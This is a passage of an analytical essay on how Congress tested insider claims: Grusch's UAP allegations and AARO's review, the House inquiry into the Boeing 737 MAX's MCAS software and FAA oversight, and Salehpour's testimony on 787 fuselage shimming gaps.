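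The subcommittee had good reason to hear Grusch, because his work might well have led him to a programme that Congress had never heard of. He had been an intelligence officer for 14 years, most recently at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. From 2019 to 2021 he also served on the Pentagon's task force on unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP), the government's current term for UFOs. The task force's director asked him to identify the government's special access programmes, which even people with top-secret clearance need separate permission to see.

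### What he saw and what he heard

Grusch's evidence was mostly second-hand, as the transcript in Rev's *House Holds Hearing on UFOs and Government Transparency* shows. He testified that he was "speaking to the facts as I've been told them" and that he had interviewed more than 40 witnesses over four years, some of whom had shown him photographs and official documents. He said officials refused his request for access to the programme itself.

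Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican who described himself as sceptical, asked whether Grusch had seen the spacecraft. Grusch said he could answer only in a closed session. He had not seen any bodies. He based his statement that "biologics" came with some of the craft on what he had heard from people who, he said, still worked on the programme. From his own experience, he could report being refused access, facing reprisals, and seeing satellite and other images that he could not explain.

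Two former Navy pilots testified alongside Grusch about strange objects in the air. One, David Fravor, said that he and three colleagues had watched a white, wingless object outmanoeuvre their jets off California in 2004. The pilots' accounts made the subject seem more serious, but they could be accurate even if the government had never recovered such an object.

Burlison also asked whether one agency might recover another agency's secret aircraft and mistake it for something alien. Grusch called this hypothetical and said he knew of no such case. The question was probably the best of the day, because it put a rival explanation to the witness and needed no technical knowledge.

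Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, suggested that the Pentagon's approval of Grusch's public statements lent them some credibility. But Grusch had just told her that the reviewers considered his statements only from a security perspective. If they had no access to the alleged programme, they could not have known whether his description of it was true.

### What "credible and urgent" meant

Grusch also seemed to have an official endorsement, because the intelligence community's inspector general had reportedly found his complaint credible and urgent. McCullough and Bakaj (2022) set out the unclassified version on his behalf in *Disclosure of Urgent Concern(s); Complaint of Reprisal*, alleging that parts of the intelligence community had deliberately withheld UAP information from Congress and that Grusch had suffered reprisals for reporting this to the Defense Department's inspector general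 in 2021. The complaint does not mention crashes, craft or bodies.

His lawyers stressed this limit in June 2023, days after he went public. In a statement printed in The Debrief's *Compass Rose Attorneys Formally End Association with UAP Whistleblower David Grusch*, they said the complaint "did not speak to the specifics" of the information he was now describing. The one assertion the inspector general had found urgent and credible was that someone had inappropriately concealed information from Congress.

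An "urgent concern" is a legal category of complaint that includes allegations that someone deliberately withheld from Congress a material fact about an intelligence activity. "Urgent" therefore describes how serious the allegation would be if it were true. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint "appears credible". This screening helps determine what lawmakers should see, and it can come before any investigation.

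A later complaint, about the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, shows that an inspector general can judge a complaint urgent without finding it credible. According to KVIA, the inspector general at the time, Tamara Johnson, decided that the complaint would count as urgent if true but could not at first determine whether it was credible. She later found that one of its two allegations did not appear credible. PBS reported that her successor sent the complaint to lawmakers even though he would not have called it urgent. Newsday explained that intelligence employees can ask for an urgent complaint to go to key lawmakers even if the inspector general finds it not credible.

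In August 2023 six members of Congress asked the inspector general, Thomas Monheim, about the alleged crash-retrieval programmes. He replied on 15 September that his office had "not conducted any audit, inspection, evaluation, or review" of such programmes that would allow a full answer. His reply concerned programmes under the director of national intelligence, so it did not cover everything the Pentagon might be doing. Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, called it a "coverup", according to Fox News. But the reply is consistent with the office's legal duty, which was to decide whether Congress should hear the complaint and did not require it to find out first whether the programmes existed.

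If officials did withhold something from Congress, it could have been an ordinary weapons project rather than anything alien, and hiding such a project could still break the law.

### The wrong committee for the secrets

Luna told the hearing that officials had denied members a classified briefing beforehand because it was difficult to get a temporary clearance for Grusch, who had left the government that April. He therefore had to decline many of the most useful questions, including which companies took part, where the material was and who ran the programme.

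Grusch said he had already given much of this information to the inspector general and to the House and Senate intelligence committees, with whom he had spent eleven and a half hours. He had also asked for it to go to the armed services committees, but found no easy way to send it there. Because of these divisions between committees, the members questioning him in public did not have the details he had given in private. The White House had created a similar gap during the NSA's warrantless surveillance by restricting briefings to a few leaders.

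Matt Gaetz, another Florida Republican, told the hearing that he had gone with Burchett and Luna to Eglin Air Force Base to ask about a pilot's report. He said officials at first refused to show them the images and radar data. After an argument, the members saw one image and met the airman who had taken it, and Gaetz alone saw a radar sequence. He said he could not link the object to any human capability, and cited his seven years on the Armed Services Committee. This is a difficult technical judgement, because a camera fault or an unfamiliar angle can make an ordinary object look strange. A sensor specialist with the original data would have been much better qualified to make it.

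Monheim finally briefed members of the Oversight Committee for about 90 minutes in a secure room on 12 January 2024. The Hill's *Classified UFO briefing* reported that some members left frustrated, while others felt they understood Grusch's testimony better. Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, told NewsNation that he was more concerned than when he went in. As of four months earlier, Monheim's office had not reviewed the alleged programmes, so he may have had little to tell members about whether the programmes existed.

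### What the Pentagon's office checked

Congress had already given the job of investigating to another office, the All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO), which the Defense Department set up in July 2022 under a 2021 defence law. The following year's defence law required a written history of the government's involvement with UAP and let AARO hear UAP secrets at any level of classification, even from witnesses who had signed non-disclosure agreements.

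The first volume of that history, AARO's *Report on the Historical Record of U.S. Government Involvement* (2024), came out in March. The office had searched classified and public archives and interviewed about 30 people, some of whom had first spoken to members of Congress or their staff. It took the programmes they named or described to the officials who control secret programmes at the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the Department of Homeland Security. According to AARO, all of these officials gave it "full, unrestricted access". It could therefore compare a witness's account of a time and place with what the government had been doing there at the time.

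AARO found no evidence that the government or any company had ever possessed or copied extraterrestrial technology. It disproved most of the witnesses' claims and left some for a second volume.

AARO's best evidence came from physical and documentary tests. One witness led it to a piece of metal that had supposedly come from a spacecraft that crashed in the 1940s or 1950s. AARO and a scientific laboratory analysed the metal and found a man-made alloy, mostly magnesium with some zinc and bismuth. Another witness pointed to a leaked intelligence estimate from 1961. The document was too short, wrongly formatted and missing the usual distribution markings, and neither the CIA nor the NSA had any record of it.

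Some of the other evidence was weaker. Executives of the accused companies denied the allegations on the record, and a former CIA official signed a statement saying he knew nothing about recovered craft. These denials have some value because the people making them could get into trouble for lying, but people running such a programme would probably deny it too.

### How real secrets became alien ones

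AARO found that many of its witnesses had named real secret programmes but lacked the access to know what they were for. One man had seen an object moving oddly at a military site in the 1990s. The Pentagon was testing a secret craft there at the time, and its characteristics closely matched his description. He had separately overheard a conversation about "aliens" observing a materials test, and AARO found that a test unit at the base had a nickname with alien connotations.

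A third story was that an officer had touched an alien craft. The officer denied it and suggested that he might have talked about touching an F-117 stealth fighter, though he could not remember the conversation. His explanation is only a guess at how the story began, and it is much less convincing than the match with the secret test.

Two programmes came closer to Grusch's description. The first, code-named KONA BLUE, was a proposal to the Department of Homeland Security. Its supporters believed that the government was hiding alien craft and wanted a secret programme to study any they could obtain. The department rejected the proposal, which never received any material. The second was an existing intelligence programme that officials expanded in 2021, without sufficient justification, to include reverse-engineering UAP. It never recovered anything, and the government shut it down.

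So for a time the US did have a secret programme whose remit included reverse-engineering UAP. An officer who learned of that remit and was then refused further access could reasonably have suspected that there was something to reverse-engineer. AARO does not name its witnesses or say whether Grusch made this mistake, but an honest and well-placed person could plausibly have made it.

AARO also traced most modern versions of the story to a small group who had worked together on UAP projects since at least 2009. Some of the group had helped to expand the intelligence programme. If many of Grusch's 40 witnesses had heard the story from this group, they would provide much less support than 40 independent observers. An investigator could find out by asking each witness who had told them the story and what they had seen themselves. According to Grusch, only a few of his sources had spoken to AARO,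 so it could not do this for all of them.

### Can the department clear itself?

Grusch's supporters object that AARO is part of the department it was investigating. The Debrief pointed out that the office reports to the leaders of the Defense Department and the intelligence community. The same article argued that the law had asked for a detailed history of UAP, and that AARO had instead delivered a summary of the government's flawed investigations. Because the witnesses are anonymous, outsiders cannot tell who made each rejected claim.

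The objection is serious, because the Energy Department's first review of safety culture at Hanford missed problems that a later review with outside experts found, and Clapper gave the Senate a false answer about the NSA's telephone records. It does not account for the alloy or the forged estimate, but it gives outsiders less reason to accept the assurance that AARO saw every relevant programme, which they have to take on trust.

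Grusch is partly responsible for one gap in the investigation. According to a Department of Defense record, AARO invited him to speak in a secure room and reminded him that the law allowed it to hear anything he knew about UAP. He had earlier agreed to an interview, but then declined more than once, citing security concerns. He told the House hearing that he had raised his concerns with AARO's future director, Sean Kirkpatrick, in April 2022, and that Kirkpatrick never followed up. This may explain why he distrusted the office. But he said he had already given the exact locations to the inspector general, so it is hard to see what secret he would have protected by keeping them from AARO.

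From outside, a well-hidden programme looks much the same as a non-existent one. In both cases officials deny it exists, the archives contain no record of it and nobody gets permission to visit. Burchett joked at the hearing that if Congress announced a trip to Area 51, the secret test site in Nevada, the moving vans would get there first. Anyone who reasons this way can treat an empty hangar as further evidence of a cover-up, so no inspection could count against the claim.

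Congress therefore needs tests whose results would differ depending on whether Grusch is right. Such tests should be possible, because he says he knows the programmes' names and locations, the companies involved and how officials diverted the money. AARO says that every authentic programme its witnesses named had been properly reported to the defence or intelligence committees. Members and cleared staff of those committees could compare Grusch's names with the programmes they know about, without relying on AARO. A name missing from their files but present in a contractor's accounts would be strong evidence for him.

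Security-cleared auditors from outside the Pentagon could also check Grusch's allegation that contractors overcharged the government and spent the surplus on the hidden programmes. Such payments should leave traces in contracts, invoices and payrolls, which are harder to remove than the contents of one building. A team with a materials scientist could visit the locations unannounced, then publish an unclassified conclusion, much as Anderson did after examining Britain's bulk powers. Finding nothing would be strong evidence against the programmes Grusch described, though it would not rule out every secret programme.

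Until somebody does this, AARO has the better case. It has offered specific explanations for individual stories, while Grusch and his supporters have not publicly produced a craft, an authentic programme document or a piece of alien metal.

### Hearings, bills and releases up to 2026

When Grusch testified, the Senate was considering an amendment, backed by then majority leader Chuck Schumer, to create a commission with broad powers to declassify UAP records. A commission outside the Pentagon would have partly answered the complaint about AARO's independence. But Schumer's effort fell short, according to the Observer-Reporter's *What happened on the grassy knoll at Dealey Plaza in Dallas?*

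Members were still pursuing the subject in September 2025, when a House task force on declassification heard from Dylan Borland, another insider who had taken his account to the intelligence community's inspector general. On 8 May 2026 the Trump administration began publishing UAP files on a government website. The first release included photographs, videos, military records and witness accounts connected to unresolved sightings. Outside specialists can now examine this material and may resolve some of the sightings. The files are much less useful for testing Grusch's claim, because the administration chooses what to publish and readers cannot tell whether a missing file was withheld or never existed.

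Grusch joined members of both parties at the Capitol on 9 June 2026 to press for the UAP Disclosure Act (KPRC AM 950, *Push For UAP Disclosure Comes To U.S. Capitol*, 2026). Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who had questioned him in 2023, said that he did not know the full truth but "I know we're being lied to" (Curl, *Congressional Leaders Demand UFO Transparency, Whistleblower Protections*, 2026). Moskowitz has good grounds for saying that officials have withheld information from members, but he would need evidence that alien craft exist to show that officials are lying about them.

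## The Boeing 737 MAX investigation in the House, 2019 to 2020

In March 2019 the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee began investigating the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that had crashed twice in five months, killing all 346 people on board. The committee examined how Boeing had designed the aircraft and why the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners as safe, had approved it. It could draw on two accident investigations and eventually about 600,000 pages of records. By contrast, the members of Congress who pursued Grusch's claims never got an authentic document about the programme he described.

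### How the software pushed the nose down

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided to put larger engines on its 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new aircraft. The 737 sits close to the ground, so engineers had to mount the new engines higher and further forward. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle gets too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. In one test manoeuvre at a high angle, the control column slackened as pilots pulled it back, but FAA rules require a smoother response.

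Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), MCAS was meant to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s. A sensor on the side of the nose measured the angle of attack. If the reading passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any action by the pilots.

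The MAX had a sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, MCAS pushed the nose down as though the aircraft were about to stall. The pilots could bring the nose back up, but MCAS would push it down again if the false reading continued. To stop this, they had to recognise the problem and use two switches to cut power to the stabiliser's motor.

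In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed, but did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a sensor failed. Hours after managers approved the change, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the change. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

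On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat worked out what was happening and told the crew to use the switches. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next morning another crew took off from Jakarta in the same aircraft, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

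On 10 March 2019 a sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

### Records, interviews and insiders

The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's inquiry lasted 18 months. Its report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), records five hearings, two dozen official interviews and 23 letters, 12 of them requests for records. The committee obtained documents from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. The Democratic majority's staff, under the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, wrote the report. They also consulted aviation experts, software developers and former employees of Boeing and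 the FAA.

Several insiders brought the committee documents or told it where the problems were. One gave it a 2016 Boeing survey of "authorized representatives", Boeing employees who check designs on the FAA's behalf. Of those who answered, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. If the committee had not known about the survey, it might easily have failed to ask for it.

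Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified in December 2019 about the risk that debris from a broken engine could cut the MAX's rudder cable. At least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, had advised against accepting the design, but managers overruled them. Internal FAA papers supported Collins's account. How dangerous the cable was is a technical judgement that could not be made from the papers alone, but agreement among so many specialists is good evidence that the concern was serious. The committee found no persuasive rebuttal from the managers.

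Some findings needed no engineering knowledge. The MAX was supposed to have an alert that told pilots when its two sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that the alert did not work on most of the fleet, and it planned to wait until 2020 to fix it. A year later Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as though it worked. It told its customers about the fault only after the first crash. The FAA held that the aircraft could meet safety rules without the alert, but that Boeing had to make it work once it was part of the approved design.

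The FAA's records arrived slowly. Seventeen months after its first request, the committee still could not find out how much material was outstanding.

Because the inquiry began after the crashes, its staff knew what to look for. By March 2019 the software function MCAS was already the main suspected cause, so they could search Boeing's emails for it. Before the first crash, the few worried messages about MCAS were among hundreds of thousands of pages, and nobody outside Boeing had much reason to ask for them. The engineers who wrote those messages had raised their concerns with colleagues, and the committee found no evidence that they had told the FAA.

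### Could pilots react in four seconds?

Boeing relied on pilots to stop MCAS if it malfunctioned. It assumed they would treat the problem as a "runaway stabiliser", a known fault with a standard procedure, and respond within about four seconds. That response time matched FAA guidance for a runaway stabiliser.

Boeing had evidence against this by November 2012, when two of its pilots tried to handle the fault in a simulator. One, with some teamwork, responded in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic". An engineer then asked colleagues whether to rate the failure as catastrophic, on the assumption that some pilots would respond too slowly.

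The rating affected the design because, under FAA guidance, the failure of a single component should not cause a catastrophe. A catastrophic rating would have made a system that relied on one sensor very hard to defend. Boeing kept a lower rating, which did not require a backup sensor.

Engineers repeatedly asked about the risk of sensor failure. In December 2015 one engineer, an authorized representative, asked, "Are we vulnerable to single AOA [angle of attack] sensor failures". In June 2016, after a test pilot had trouble countering MCAS, the same engineer asked what would happen if the sensor data were wrong. A colleague replied that MCAS "shuts down immediately", but it did not do so on either accident flight. Participants in a meeting a week later concluded that other systems would also react to a failed sensor and that MCAS needed no redesign.

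The ten-second result appeared in six internal Boeing documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorized representatives had prepared, reviewed or received them. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA about it. Boeing said it had no duty to do so. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that he learned of the result only while preparing for his interview with them. He also said he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly when he approved the 2016 redesign.

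Teal played down the result by saying he had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. The committee replied that a trained test pilot had tried to intervene and been too slow. This is a good answer, but the test was small, with two pilots and one demanding manoeuvre, and took place more than three years before the redesign. The result should have prompted Boeing to run more tests, but it could not show how often airline crews would fail.

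The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, supplied better evidence in September 2019. It studied both accident flights and the earlier Lion Air flight, and found that none of the three crews had responded as Boeing assumed. It also found that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor can trigger. In the real emergencies, the pilots' control columns shook and their instruments gave conflicting speeds and altitudes, so the crews had a harder problem to diagnose than the test pilot who took ten seconds.

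The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by specialists from the FAA, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities, found no studies that supported the FAA's guidance on pilot reaction times. It noted that analyses of past accidents showed pilots sometimes taking much longer to react than the guidance assumed.

Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, set up this panel himself, which makes its criticism of the agency more credible. The panel found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying it, according to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019). Insurance Journal (2019) reported that the panel also found the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design.

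The committee relied heavily on the panel and the NTSB for its conclusions about reaction time. This was sensible, since both had expertise that congressional staff lacked. The committee added evidence from Boeing's emails and its own interviews, which showed that people inside the company had seen the problem years earlier. The claim that Boeing had assumed too short a reaction time held up. The FAA (2021) also accepted the engineers' underlying concerns, listing the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the MAX.

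### The FAA's estimate of 15 more crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency order reminding pilots how to stop a runaway stabiliser. The agency let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Officials had deleted a mention of MCAS from a draft of the order. Stephen Dickson, who later became the FAA's administrator, explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused a crew in an emergency. But without it, pilots could not learn from the order what was moving their stabiliser.

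In December 2018 FAA specialists estimated that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, the fleet would have more than 15 fatal crashes over its life, killing over 2,900 people. At a hearing a year later, DeFazio asked Dickson whether the FAA should have grounded the MAX once it had this estimate.

The estimate of 15 crashes covered 30 years and 4,800 aircraft, but fewer than 400 were flying by March 2019. If every aircraft flew for the full 30 years, 15 crashes would mean about one for every 9,600 years of service by a single aircraft. The FAA expected a fix by July, and about 400 aircraft flying for seven months add up to some 230 such years. On these rough figures, the chance of another crash before the fix was about 2 per cent, which is high for a modern airliner but much less alarming than the forecast of 15 crashes suggests.

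However, the specialists had assumed that only one pilot in a hundred would fail to respond properly. If half failed, the risk would be 50 times as high, and another crash before July would be more likely than not. The committee thought the assumption far too optimistic, given that one of Boeing's own test pilots had responded too slowly. The three flights the NTSB examined also suggest that the assumption was too optimistic. They are a small sample and include both crashes, so they probably exaggerate the failure rate, but even the crew that landed safely needed help from a third pilot. A legislator could have found this weakness by asking what the one-in-a-hundred figure was based on.

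The committee also tried to find out what officials had known. Dickson testified that the FAA did not know the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made the estimate. He later acknowledged in writing that the agency knew after the accident that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. Bahrami told staff that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate, and the FAA refused to say who had seen it. The documents show that the agency's specialists had calculated a serious risk and that the FAA knew MCAS was involved, but not which senior leaders knew about the estimate.

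On 14 February 2019, less than a month before the second MAX crash, Bahrami and other officials briefed DeFazio and Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee. They described the Lion Air accident as a "one-off". The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee recalled that the officials put most of the blame on the pilots. Like the senators briefed on the NSA's surveillance, the two chairmen heard about the risk from officials who were defending their own decision.

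### Ed Pierson and the factory

Ed Pierson, a retired naval officer, was a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington, that built the MAX. In June 2018, four months before the first crash, he emailed Scott Campbell, the head of the 737 programme, to warn that pressure to meet the production schedule was harming quality and safety. He wrote that he hesitated to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. When they met in July, Pierson said the military would stop production over such problems. By Pierson's account, Campbell answered that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing continued to increase production after the meeting.

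Pierson told the committee about this in December 2019. His email proves that he gave a serious warning before anyone died. He has also argued that disorder in the factory contributed to the crashes, but that claim requires evidence linking the factory to the failed sensors. The committee named production pressure as one of its main themes, but it attributed the crashes to design flaws, faulty assumptions about pilots, and poor management at Boeing and the FAA, and did not list factory defects as a cause.

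In the Lion Air case, the sensor's history is strong evidence against him. The sensor that gave the fatal readings was a replacement, fitted after the aircraft left Renton. It had previously flown on another airline's older 737 and had been rebuilt by a Florida repair firm whose certificate the FAA later revoked. A factory fault might explain why the original sensor needed replacing, but it would not explain the replacement's bad readings.

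The Ethiopian case is less clear. The aircraft was nearly new and had no known technical trouble before the flight. Ethiopia's final accident report, in December 2022, gave Pierson's explanation some official support by blaming the false readings on electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production. The U.S. NTSB rejected this finding and concluded that something, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor. Even if Pierson is right about the source of the fault, a faulty sensor would have been much less dangerous if MCAS had compared its readings with those of the second sensor.

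### The Republicans' objections

Sam Graves, the committee's senior Republican and a pilot, had argued early in the inquiry that pilots trained in the United States would have coped with the emergency. Daniel Carey, who led the American Airlines pilots' union, told the committee in June 2019 that this kind of claim was "presumptuous and not supported by fact". The captains of the two crashed planes each had more than 5,000 hours on 737s, although the Ethiopian first officer had only 207. Flight hours don't prove that a pilot can handle a rare fault, but Graves's argument is hard to sustain when one of Boeing's test pilots reacted too slowly in a simulator.

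His claim that the design was not the only problem was better supported. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and its mechanic had given investigators photographs of a different aircraft as proof of the repair. The captain's incomplete log entry also left the next crew without useful information. These failures help explain the first crash, but a safe design should tolerate some poor maintenance and an incomplete log.

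When the report came out, Graves called it partisan and argued that Congress should act on experts' recommendations instead. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) states that majority staff prepared the report. A joint report would have been more persuasive, since Republican staff would have had a reason to challenge weak inferences. Some of the language in the committee's report is also stronger than the evidence, such as the charge that Boeing and the FAA "gambled with the public's safety". However, its main conclusions on MCAS and pilot reaction time closely follow those of the NTSB and the international panel, the kind of experts whose advice Graves wanted Congress to take.

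Boeing and the FAA argued that the certification had complied with the regulations. DeFazio's staff largely accepted that Boeing had often broken no rule, but they argued that the rules needed changing if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months.

### Ewbank, the Senate and the 2020 law

Graves and DeFazio agreed on much of the remedy and jointly sponsored a House bill to reform certification later that September. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can operate safety-critical functions without a command from the pilots, including how it might fail. Such a rule would have made it much harder for Boeing to withhold the simulator result. The act also extended federal whistleblower protection to people who work for aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers.

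The Senate Commerce Committee credited several insiders with shaping the law, including Collins, Pierson and Curtis Ewbank, a former Boeing engineer. Ewbank had complained internally in 2019 that managers had rejected safety improvements to the MAX because of their cost. One was synthetic airspeed, already used on the 787, which calculates the aircraft's speed from other measurements to detect faulty readings.

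Boeing's emails support Ewbank's account of the decision. They show that an engineer proposed synthetic airspeed for the MAX in 2013 and that managers refused, partly because of cost and partly because it might have led the FAA to require simulator training for pilots. Boeing had a strong reason to avoid that requirement, because under its contract with Southwest Airlines, which had ordered 200 MAXs, it would have had to cut the price of each by at least $1 million. None of this proves that synthetic airspeed would have prevented either crash. That depends on whether Boeing's design would have stopped MCAS or only given the pilots another warning.

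Ewbank had also written to the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2020, and the committee included his letter among the exhibits to a December 2021 report on aviation whistleblowers. According to Taddonio's *Senate Whistleblower Report* (2021), Democratic members released the report. It set out accounts from engineers and managers at Boeing, its suppliers and the FAA. According to HeraldNet's *Whistleblower report Boeing and its suppliers fall short on safety oversight*, the report concluded that Boeing and its suppliers had put undue pressure on engineers doing certification work and had retaliated against them.

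The 2020 act also required the FAA to appoint independent experts to examine the system that lets manufacturers' own employees approve designs, with a focus on Boeing. Maria Cantwell, who by then chaired the Senate committee, had pressed for the panel to include Javier de Luis, an aerospace lecturer at MIT whose sister died on the Ethiopian flight. He had the expertise to judge Boeing's answers and a personal stake in them. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Statement on Independent Expert Panel Report Critical of Boeing Safety Culture*, the panel criticised the company's safety culture. Senators returned to that subject in 2024, when another Boeing engineer, Sam Salehpour, testified about the 787.

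## Sam Salehpour's claims about the Boeing 787, 2024 onwards

On 17 April 2024 Sam Salehpour, a quality engineer at Boeing, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that hidden defects could cause a 787 to break apart in flight. The 787 had never had a fatal crash, so the senators had to decide whether there was a danger at all. The House staff who studied the 737 MAX, by contrast, knew to look for MCAS because of two crashes.

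### How the sections fit together

Boeing makes most of the 787's structure from carbon composite, layers of carbon fibre set in hardened resin. The fuselage reaches final assembly as large barrels, which mechanics join end to end in a process Gates described in *Ex-Boeing engineer, sidelined after a 787 critique, defends troubled plane*. They fit a splice plate around the inside of the joint and tighten temporary fasteners until the outer skins of the two barrels line up. Since the barrels never match perfectly, this can leave a gap between the plate and the skin on one side. Tightening the fasteners closes most gaps. Mechanics fill the rest with shims, thin pieces of fibreglass machined to fit, and then put in the permanent fasteners.

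Boeing's specification requires a shim wherever the gap exceeds 0.005 inches, about the thickness of two sheets of paper. Mechanics are supposed to hold the parts together gently while they measure the gap. If they use much more force, the parts bend towards each other and the gap looks smaller than it is, so the mechanics may leave out a shim that the joint needs. The permanent fasteners then hold the bent parts under constant stress, and each flight adds more as the cabin pressurises. Over thousands of flights, this could wear out the material around the fastener holes earlier than the designers expected.

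Metal worn out in this way develops cracks that grow. In a composite, the layers separate, which is called delamination. Much of the argument about the 787 is over whether small areas of delamination would spread.

The FAA knew about the gaps long before Salehpour went public. In June 2020 it wrote to Boeing about "multiple airframe unsafe conditions" arising from how the company joined major parts. It asked for a review of the whole shimming process and an explanation of why Boeing had removed quality inspectors from some stages of assembly. Boeing largely stopped delivering 787s for 22 months and began reworking about 120 undelivered aircraft, at a projected cost of $6.3 billion. The FAA then approved Boeing's revised production methods, according to Michigan Public (2024). But nearly 1,000 aircraft with the gaps were already in service.

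### What Salehpour told the senators

Salehpour had worked in aerospace for almost 40 years, 17 of them at Boeing. In *Written Testimony of Sam Salehpour* (2024), he said that by late 2020 Boeing was taking shortcuts to speed up production. The specification allowed 10 pounds of force per foot of joint during measurement, and he said Boeing was using about 165 times as much.

His main evidence was Boeing's inspection of 28 aircraft. He said that at two of the main joints, up to 98.7 per cent of the gaps over the limit had no shim. The largest gap in his data was 0.035 inches, seven times the limit. He also cited a presentation in which a Boeing researcher estimated that excessive force and poor shimming could cut an aircraft's safe life from 53,400 flights to 11,800. He believed the problem affected more than 1,000 aircraft, and Flying magazine reported that he wanted the whole fleet grounded.

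Salehpour made separate claims about the 777, including that he had seen workers jump on pieces of an aircraft to make them line up. He said managers had cancelled his meetings, moved him off the 787 and threatened him.

He gave the subcommittee his presentations, data and emails, so the senators had far more to check than Grusch had given the House. Boeing's records could settle his factual claims about the sizes of the gaps and the missing shims, but his claim about the shorter life was a technical judgement. Even the factual claims needed some clarification. He also described the force Boeing used as 100 pounds, which fits the figure of 165 times only if mechanics applied it at about 16 points along each foot of the joint.

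Three other witnesses testified with him: Ed Pierson, the former manager at the 737 factory; Joe Jacobsen, a former FAA engineer; and Shawn Pruchnicki, an aviation safety specialist at Ohio State University. According to Axios' *Boeing whistleblower takes aircraft flaw allegations to Senate investigators* (2024), the witnesses also criticised the FAA for relying too heavily on companies like Boeing. Nobody from Boeing or the FAA testified, so the senators could not question an engineer who disputed Salehpour's figures.

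### Boeing's answer

Boeing had replied two days earlier, at a briefing for journalists in South Carolina. The Chronicle reported that Boeing's chief structural engineer, Steve Chisholm, said the inspections had shown the "exact opposite" of what Salehpour claimed, because close to 99 per cent of the holes met the limit.

Both percentages can be correct, because Boeing counted every fastener hole it had measured, while Salehpour counted only the places where the gap was too large. For example, if 1,000 holes include ten oversized gaps and none of the ten has a shim, 99 per cent of the holes meet the limit and 100 per cent of the oversized gaps lack shims.

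The totals are harder to reconcile. Boeing said it had measured about 2,000 holes at each of five joints per aircraft, or more than a quarter of a million holes in all. If about 1 per cent failed, there were roughly 2,600 to 2,800 oversized gaps. Salehpour had told reporters that nearly 8,000 gaps lacked shims at just two of the joints. Someone with the inspection data but no knowledge of composites could have found out why the totals differed.

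Boeing's case for safety rested mainly on tests. From 2010 it had put one of the first 787s through 165,000 simulated flights on the ground, and found no structural damage. The company said that this aircraft had the same kind of gaps. In another test, engineers swung 300-pound spheres into a fuselage section until one of its stiffening rods broke. They then loaded the section 40,000 times at 15 per cent above normal, and the damage did not grow. Boeing had also inspected aircraft in service, some at their 12-year maintenance checks, and reported no fatigue in the composite structure.

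The ground test is strong evidence that gaps like those on the test aircraft don't quickly destroy a fuselage. It ran for 14 times the shortened life of 11,800 flights given in the researcher's presentation. But that figure was an estimate of how long an aircraft could operate safely, and such estimates normally include a margin, so an aircraft could outlast the estimate without disproving it. One test aircraft also cannot show how much worse the worst-built aircraft in the fleet might be. If Boeing began using more force only after it built the test aircraft, the test would not have covered the change that worried Salehpour. He said he had asked repeatedly for tests that justified the higher force, and that nobody at Boeing could cite any.

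The impact test is evidence about whether damage to a composite spreads, but it did not reproduce a joint whose fasteners hold bent parts together for decades. The clean service record is reassuring but fairly short. An aircraft making two flights a day takes 16 years to reach 11,800 flights, and the oldest 787s had carried passengers for less than 13 years when Salehpour testified.

### A retired engineer checks the numbers

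After the hearing, The Seattle Times asked John Hart-Smith, a retired Boeing engineer and a leading authority on composite structures, to examine the data Salehpour had used. Hart-Smith had no obvious reason to protect the company, because managers had sidelined him for warning against building the 787 from one-piece barrels.

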